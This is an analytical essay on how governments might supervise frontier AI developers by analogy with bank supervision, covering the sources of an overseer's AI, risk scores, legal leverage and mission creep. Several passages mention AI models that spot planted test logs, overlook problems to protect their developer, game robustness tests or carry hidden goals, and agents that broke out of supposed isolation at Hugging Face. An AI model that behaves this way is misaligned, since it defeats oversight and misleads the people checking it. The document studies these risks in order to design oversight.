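An overseer can test a model by adding a few logs with known problems to those it reviews and counting how many of the problems it finds. This would reveal general carelessness, but it might not reveal a secret loyalty if the model could distinguish the planted logs from real ones, or if it overlooked only the problems most damaging to its developer.

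### Alternatives to the developer's own model

An overseer can choose a different source for its AI, but each alternative gives up something.

| Source of the overseer's AI | Likely capability | Main threat to independence | Who could cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseen developer's public model | Behind its internal models | Bias towards its maker; exposure of the overseer's questions | The developer or its government |
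| Rival developer's model | Close to the frontier | The rival's own interests; shared blind spots | The rival or its government |
| Open-weight model | Months behind | Flaws or biases from its maker | Nobody, once downloaded |
| Government-built model | Probably far behind | Bias towards the officials who control it | The government |
| Early access to the overseen developer's model | About equal | Bias towards its maker | The developer, unless a law or contract prevents it |

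There is no obvious reason to expect a rival's model to protect the developer under review, but it might be biased against that developer. The overseer would also have to run the model in isolation, because sending one company's secrets to another company's servers would be unacceptable. Rivals also train on much of the same data, so their models may miss the same problems. If two models each miss 20 percent of problems and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4 percent. If they miss exactly the same problems, the second model adds nothing. The overseer could have people investigate wherever the two disagree, but it shouldn't assume that agreement means safety.

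An open-weight model solves more of these problems. The overseer can run it on its own computers, keep its questions secret, inspect the model's internals and retrain it for the task. No company or foreign government can take it back. But makers of open-weight models usually don't publish the training data, which auditors may need to find a goal hidden in the model.

Danielsson notes that Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, though OpenAI and Google have also released some. Western governments may be reluctant to use Chinese models for sensitive work. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that regulators were already asking banks about Chinese-built models in October.

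A model built for the government would in principle give it the most control, but cost makes this the least realistic option. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest a compromise in which authorities work with AI vendors in their own country, where they have more control. The Bank of Korea runs its own platform on a domestic model. This doesn't help the United States much with frontier AI, because its leading vendors are the companies it would be overseeing. Countries without a frontier developer would probably have to accept a weaker model.

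Public ownership doesn't guarantee independence either. The Foundation for American Innovation worries that the executive branch could want models that favour its own officials. The federal bodies that could check for this bias are part of the executive branch, which also buys developers' products and controls export licences. The foundation proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office. The evaluator would also need access to models' weights and training data, since the auditors who could only send prompts failed to find the hidden goal.

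Early access to the developer's own model is the most direct way to close a lag in capability. Britain and the United States already get some models before release to test them. An agreement could also let the overseer use each new model for its own work from the day the developer's employees start using it. To avoid the problems of 2026, the agreement would have to cover bank supervisors and other agencies that need the model, include a version without the usual restrictions on security work, and stop the developer from withdrawing access because of an unwelcome finding. The overseer would also need to run the model where the developer couldn't read the overseer's prompts.

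Such an agreement gives the overseer tools equal to the developer's, but the overseer may not be able to trust them. It could sensibly use the developer's newest model to search for problems, then have people repeat the most important checks with a model from another source. When only the developer's model is capable enough to do a check, the overseer cannot independently confirm a finding of no problems, and it should say so when it reports one.

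## Where the comparison between banks and AI developers fails

Most proposals for overseeing AI developers borrow from banking, so they depend on the two industries being alike in relevant ways. Wills argues for supervision mainly because nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. Fixed rules would soon be out of date, and the worst dangers are still speculative. Supervisors could watch developers closely, build expertise and hold off on restrictions until they found something wrong.

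*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should supervise an industry only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal.

Others who want a permanent team for each developer argue from precedent. Governments watch banks and nuclear plants continuously but inspect most industries only now and then. These advocates attribute the difference to five features of the firms watched continuously: they have strong incentives to game fixed rules, are hard to understand from outside, can become dangerous quickly, could do enormous harm, and are few enough to make close attention practical. Frontier AI developers seem to share all five.

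The comparison assumes that governments supervise banks for good reasons, but politics and past crises also shaped the system. The five features mostly support Wills's first two conditions. They show why a government might need to supervise an industry, but a supervisor with far less expertise than the firms it oversees could still fail.

### How well the features match

Some AI models recognise a test and change their behaviour, whereas a bad loan stays the same when an examiner reviews it. Banks and AI developers also both have reasons to game rules. A bank can hold less capital by choosing favourable assumptions for its risk models, and a developer can train its models to do well on known safety tests. An overseer who can ask unexpected questions has some protection against both tactics, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested.

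Large banks and frontier models are both hard for outsiders to understand, but someone at a bank can usually explain how a trade works and what could go wrong with it. Supervisors can learn this from the bank's staff. Nobody fully understands why a frontier model behaves as it does, so the developer's staff cannot answer some of the government's questions. The capability gap is smaller on those questions, but closing it would also achieve less.

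AI changes faster than banking. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in two days, but the weaknesses behind its collapse took years to build up. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that AI capabilities advance over weeks or quarters, which leaves supervisors less time to form a judgement than a credit cycle does. A twelve-month supervision plan could be out of date within months. Bank supervisors are also struggling to keep up. Michael Hsu wrote for the Systemic Risk Centre that they must "10x", or become ten times better, even as they lose staff. The speed of AI development therefore strengthens the case for continuous oversight, but it also makes a shortage of skilled people more harmful.

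The stakes justify the expense of assigning supervisors to AI developers. Suppose an overseer assigned 21 people, the New York Fed's average for a large bank, to each of five developers, at $1 million per person. That would cost $105 million a year, which would be worth spending if it cut the yearly chance of a $10.5 billion disaster by one percentage point. Economists can estimate how much supervision reduces the risk of bank failure because thousands of banks have failed, but they can't make a similar estimate for AI catastrophes.

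There are still few frontier developers to supervise, but that helps less if others can soon copy what they build. Open-weight models already match the hacking ability of leading closed models within months, and no government can station supervisors with everyone who downloads one. A government that supervised the leading companies would get early warning of abilities that will soon spread, but it wouldn't control the people who get them later.

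### No agreed measure of safety

After the savings and loan crisis, Congress required bank supervisors to sort banks by how much capital they hold. When a bank drops into a lower category, supervisors must take some measures and may choose others, without having to persuade the bank that it is in danger. AI overseers have no comparable number to settle a disagreement with a developer over whether a model is too dangerous to release.

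Supervision can work to some extent without an accepted measure. Tarullo notes that US agencies adopted their first binding capital rule in 1985, more than 120 years after federal bank supervision began. Before 1985, they used crude ratios as guidelines, and examiners judged whether a bank that fell short was in trouble. But those examiners could start from the bank's accounts. Mehta observes that AI capability has no equivalent of a balance sheet, whose two sides have to match. An accepted measure can also mislead, as Silicon Valley Bank's healthy-looking capital did.

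On balance, the lack of a measure like the capital ratio makes the capability gap matter more in AI oversight. A bank examiner of modest skill can see that a ratio has fallen below its limit, but an AI overseer has to rely on expert judgement, which a developer with more experts can dispute indefinitely.

### Capital-style buffers for AI

Mehta proposes to create such measures for the models that developers use internally. The idea comes from the rules on bank capital, which multiply each asset by a weight for its risk and require capital in proportion to the total. If the requirement is 8 percent, $100 million of loans with a weight of 100 percent needs $8 million of capital, while $100 million of government bonds with a weight of zero needs none. Mehta would score each AI model in three ways:

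- **Effective Compute-at-Risk** estimates how much damage a model could do. It multiplies the computation used in training by a score for the model's autonomy and a score for its reach (how many users and other systems it can affect), each between 0 and 1.
- **Cumulative Red-Team Hours** adds up the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has deep access.
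- **Alignment Robustness Score** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

A model that could do a lot of damage, has had little testing or behaves unreliably would need stricter isolation, slower deployment and more audits. Requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities were improving unusually fast, much as regulators can demand extra capital from banks during a credit boom.

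If a model scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach, its compute-at-risk is 10 percent of its training computation. If the developer connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.8, the figure quadruples, although the model is unchanged. For testing, Mehta gives illustrative weights under which an hour spent only sending prompts counts one-fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model's internals.

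Choosing the scores is difficult. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, so an assessor would probably have given them a low score for reach just before the attack. Mehta would set a minimum reach score for very capable models, which would help only if the minimum were high enough. A model that recognised the robustness tests could also get a better score than its actual robustness justified.

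Developers would have an incentive to pick low scores, just as banks have an incentive to estimate low risk when they use their own models. International rules limit how much banks can benefit by requiring their risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta wants similar standard tables for AI, so that any trained evaluator would give a model about the same score.

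Somebody would first have to show that the scores track real danger. Mehta concedes that the scheme could give false assurance, and wants to test it in simulated emergencies before anyone relies on it. If it worked, the capability gap would matter less, because officials with less expertise could enforce the requirements. Until the scores are validated, those officials would still need an expert to tell them whether a score meant anything.

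### Where supervisors get their leverage

Only a government provides the charter a bank needs to operate, the deposit insurance that reassures its customers, and the central bank loans it may need in an emergency. Tarullo, drawing on a history of supervision by Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta, explains that early supervisors got much of their influence from the power to refuse them.

*Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2025) argues that the government has in effect guaranteed the financial system and uses supervision to manage the risk it has taken on. Banks manage their own risks day to day, and the government bears the risk that remains. Deposit insurance made that commitment definite in the 1930s. Banks benefit from the guarantee even if they resent their examiners.

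Banks accept supervision in return for a charter and public insurance of their deposits. AI developers have no such bargain with the government, since they can train a model without a charter and no public fund insures their customers. Governments can pressure them in other ways, but only some of these were designed for AI safety.

| Source of leverage | What a government can do | Main weakness |
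|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model; fine it up to 3 percent of turnover | Applies to the European market, so it may miss models used only internally |
| California's law | Seek up to $1 million per violation | Cannot stop a release |
| Government purchasing | Refuse to buy, or attach safety conditions to contracts | The government may need the product |
| Export controls | Cut off foreign users, as a US directive did in June 2026 | Do little about dangers inside the United States |
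| Computing | Forbid very large training runs by unsupervised companies | No such law exists in the United States |

Maximum fines are much larger in the EU than in California. For a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum is $1.5 billion. Thomas estimates that California's maximum for one violation is about what a good AI engineer costs for a year. At the federal level, neither the US testing center nor the bureau that runs export controls can require developers to report AI incidents, as Mehta notes.

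Congress could create something like a bank charter. Under Wills's proposal, the law would forbid developers to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) makes a similar case and discusses publicly naming offenders, revoking licences and denying access to the market. A milder first step would be to register frontier models, which *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) treats as part of the basic infrastructure that later rules would need.

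Leverage can also come from private parties. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that when the United States had no central bank, New York's banks let their clearing house inspect any member subject to rumours, publish the results and expel banks that failed. They suggest that insurers, investors and cloud providers could similarly refuse to deal with AI developers that reject supervision. This is still only a proposal, and a cloud provider may not want to lose one of its largest customers.

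How much the capability gap matters depends on the overseer's powers. The US center can't stop a release, so if extra experts helped it find a danger, it could only publicise the danger or try to persuade the developer to act. New powers might therefore do more good there than new staff. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but a mistaken order would hurt many businesses and users, so officials who aren't sure of their evidence may never issue one.

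### Harm that nobody can undo

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can close it, pay the insured depositors and sell what remains. The central bank can lend to other banks to stop the panic from spreading. Mehta points out that governments have no comparable remedy if a dangerous AI system spreads out of control. A developer also cannot recall a model once somebody has stolen its weights.

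Financial and AI failures differ less in how reversible they are than it first appears. Tarullo cites considerable evidence that financial crises permanently lower a country's economic output relative to its earlier path. Many AI failures can be fixed. For example, a developer can withdraw a faulty product, and Hugging Face survived the attack on its systems.

The capability gap matters much more for harms that really are irreversible. A bank examiner who misses a weakness this year may catch it next year, and if she doesn't, deposit insurance limits the damage. An AI overseer may have only one chance to prevent the harm, and may have to decide on weaker evidence because the harm could happen before there is proof. Acting early without stopping many harmless projects takes more skill than intervening after the danger is obvious.

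### Governments as customers

Governments depend on banks too. In *Why Supervise Banks?*, Menand (2021) describes banking as a kind of outsourcing, in which specially chartered banks create money and supervisors oversee their managers. A government can't close all its large banks, however badly they behave. But it can usually sell a failed bank to another one, and its examiners don't need a bank's products to examine that bank.

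AI developers sell to the governments that oversee them, and may supply the tools that overseers use. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that some governments also rely on developers for investment returns or taxes. There are about five companies at the frontier, so replacing one is difficult. If an overseer wanted to withdraw a model that the armed forces used every day, the defence ministry might well object.

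This dependence mainly weakens a government's willingness to act, and more testers wouldn't fix that. The dependence could also narrow the capability gap a little, because departments that use a model learn about its faults, but they would have to share what they learned. In 2026 the National Security Agency apparently had access to Claude Mythos while the Federal Reserve was still asking for it.

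### Regulating companies instead of models

The banking comparison works better for deciding what the law should cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) contrast banks with drug manufacturers. A manufacturer's later actions rarely make a drug it has already shipped more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But if a bank's internal processes fail, a safe product can become risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, and that regulation should apply to companies above a certain size, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI.

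The usual alternative is to cover models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A California bill vetoed by the governor in 2024 would have set the threshold at 10^26 operations. That September, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer before replying. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

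A law could cover models that show dangerous behaviour, but developers could then avoid regulation by not looking for it. Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. For example, an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a powerful training method.

Regulating companies makes part of the capability gap matter less, because officials can check how much a company spends without understanding its models. They would still need experts to judge what the company does. A spending threshold could also miss a developer that copied the leaders' methods and spent less, so lawmakers might have to lower the threshold as costs fell. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the covered companies would have to do, which is harder for an overseer short of expertise to decide than which companies to cover.

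### Mission creep and arbitrary power

Wills warns that supervision can spread into new areas, and bank supervision has done so. Since 1945 American bank supervisors have taken on competition policy, consumer protection and discrimination in lending. In *Private Finance, Public Power*, a set of slides for a talk, Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2026) call the system "so amenable to expansion" because discretion lets it absorb new risks. Skinner (2025) objects that from 2021 the banking agencies pursued climate goals that Congress had never assigned to them. They did so largely through private conversations and informal actions that the public couldn't see or the courts couldn't review.

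An AI overseer could similarly end up responsible for privacy, bias and the effects of chatbots on children. These may all deserve attention, but if a team of eight assigns two people to them, it has a quarter fewer people for the most severe risks. Added duties therefore widen the capability gap unless they come with more funding. Congress could limit the overseer to severe risks and give the other problems to other agencies, though a later Congress could reverse this.

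Discretion also lets officials treat companies unequally. Bank supervisors have worked mostly in secret for more than 160 years, so outsiders can rarely tell whether they were harder on one bank than another. Mehta warns that officials could use AI safety reports to spy on developers, demand hidden access to their systems or punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. Whoever was in the right, the US administration's bitter dispute with Anthropic in 2026 makes such punishment easy to imagine.

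Independent agencies offer some protection against political pressure, but perhaps less than they used to. *Bank Supervision and Article II* (Judge, 2025) says that six Supreme Court justices appeared to believe that presidents may dismiss executive officers without cause, with narrow exceptions, even where Congress has said otherwise. A supervisor who can be fired for displeasing the president may find it hard to treat his friends and enemies alike.

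Mehta's safeguards include legal limits on how officials may use the reports, a right to challenge important decisions in court, and an expiry date after which the scheme ends unless Congress renews it. Such protections make it easier to meet Wills's second condition, that the goal must outweigh the risks of discretion. More expertise is no substitute for them, because officials who understand a company better can also pressure it more effectively. Closing the capability gap without such limits could therefore make abuse more damaging.

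### Two readings of the banking record

Bank supervisors have broad powers and long experience, and they still missed the dangers at Silicon Valley Bank. That is a reason for pessimism about AI oversight, because AI overseers have fewer powers and less experience, and nobody has agreed on what they should measure. One reason for optimism is that research comparing large numbers of banks suggests that supervision makes them safer, even though banks have outmatched their supervisors for generations.

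Both can be right, because supervision can prevent many failures and still miss some very bad ones. They differ over how much failure is acceptable. Tarullo accepts that a reasonable system might allow a small number of banks to fail, because perfect safety would severely restrict lending. The same tolerance makes sense for ordinary AI failures, such as a faulty product that its maker can withdraw.

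Tolerating some failures makes much less sense when a failure could be catastrophic. Suppose one developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing an irreversible disaster, and good supervision halves it. Over twenty years, the chance of a disaster falls from about 33 percent to about 18 percent. Halving the failure rate would be an excellent result for a bank supervisor. The same reduction would justify the full cost of supervising AI, but few people would accept the remaining risk.

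Anyone who would abandon supervision because it has repeatedly failed in banking has to say what should replace it. Fixed rules depend on having something to measure, and lawsuits usually come after the harm. If these alternatives would miss even more dangers, the failures in banking are a reason to keep supervision and add other protections, such as strict limits on the most dangerous projects.
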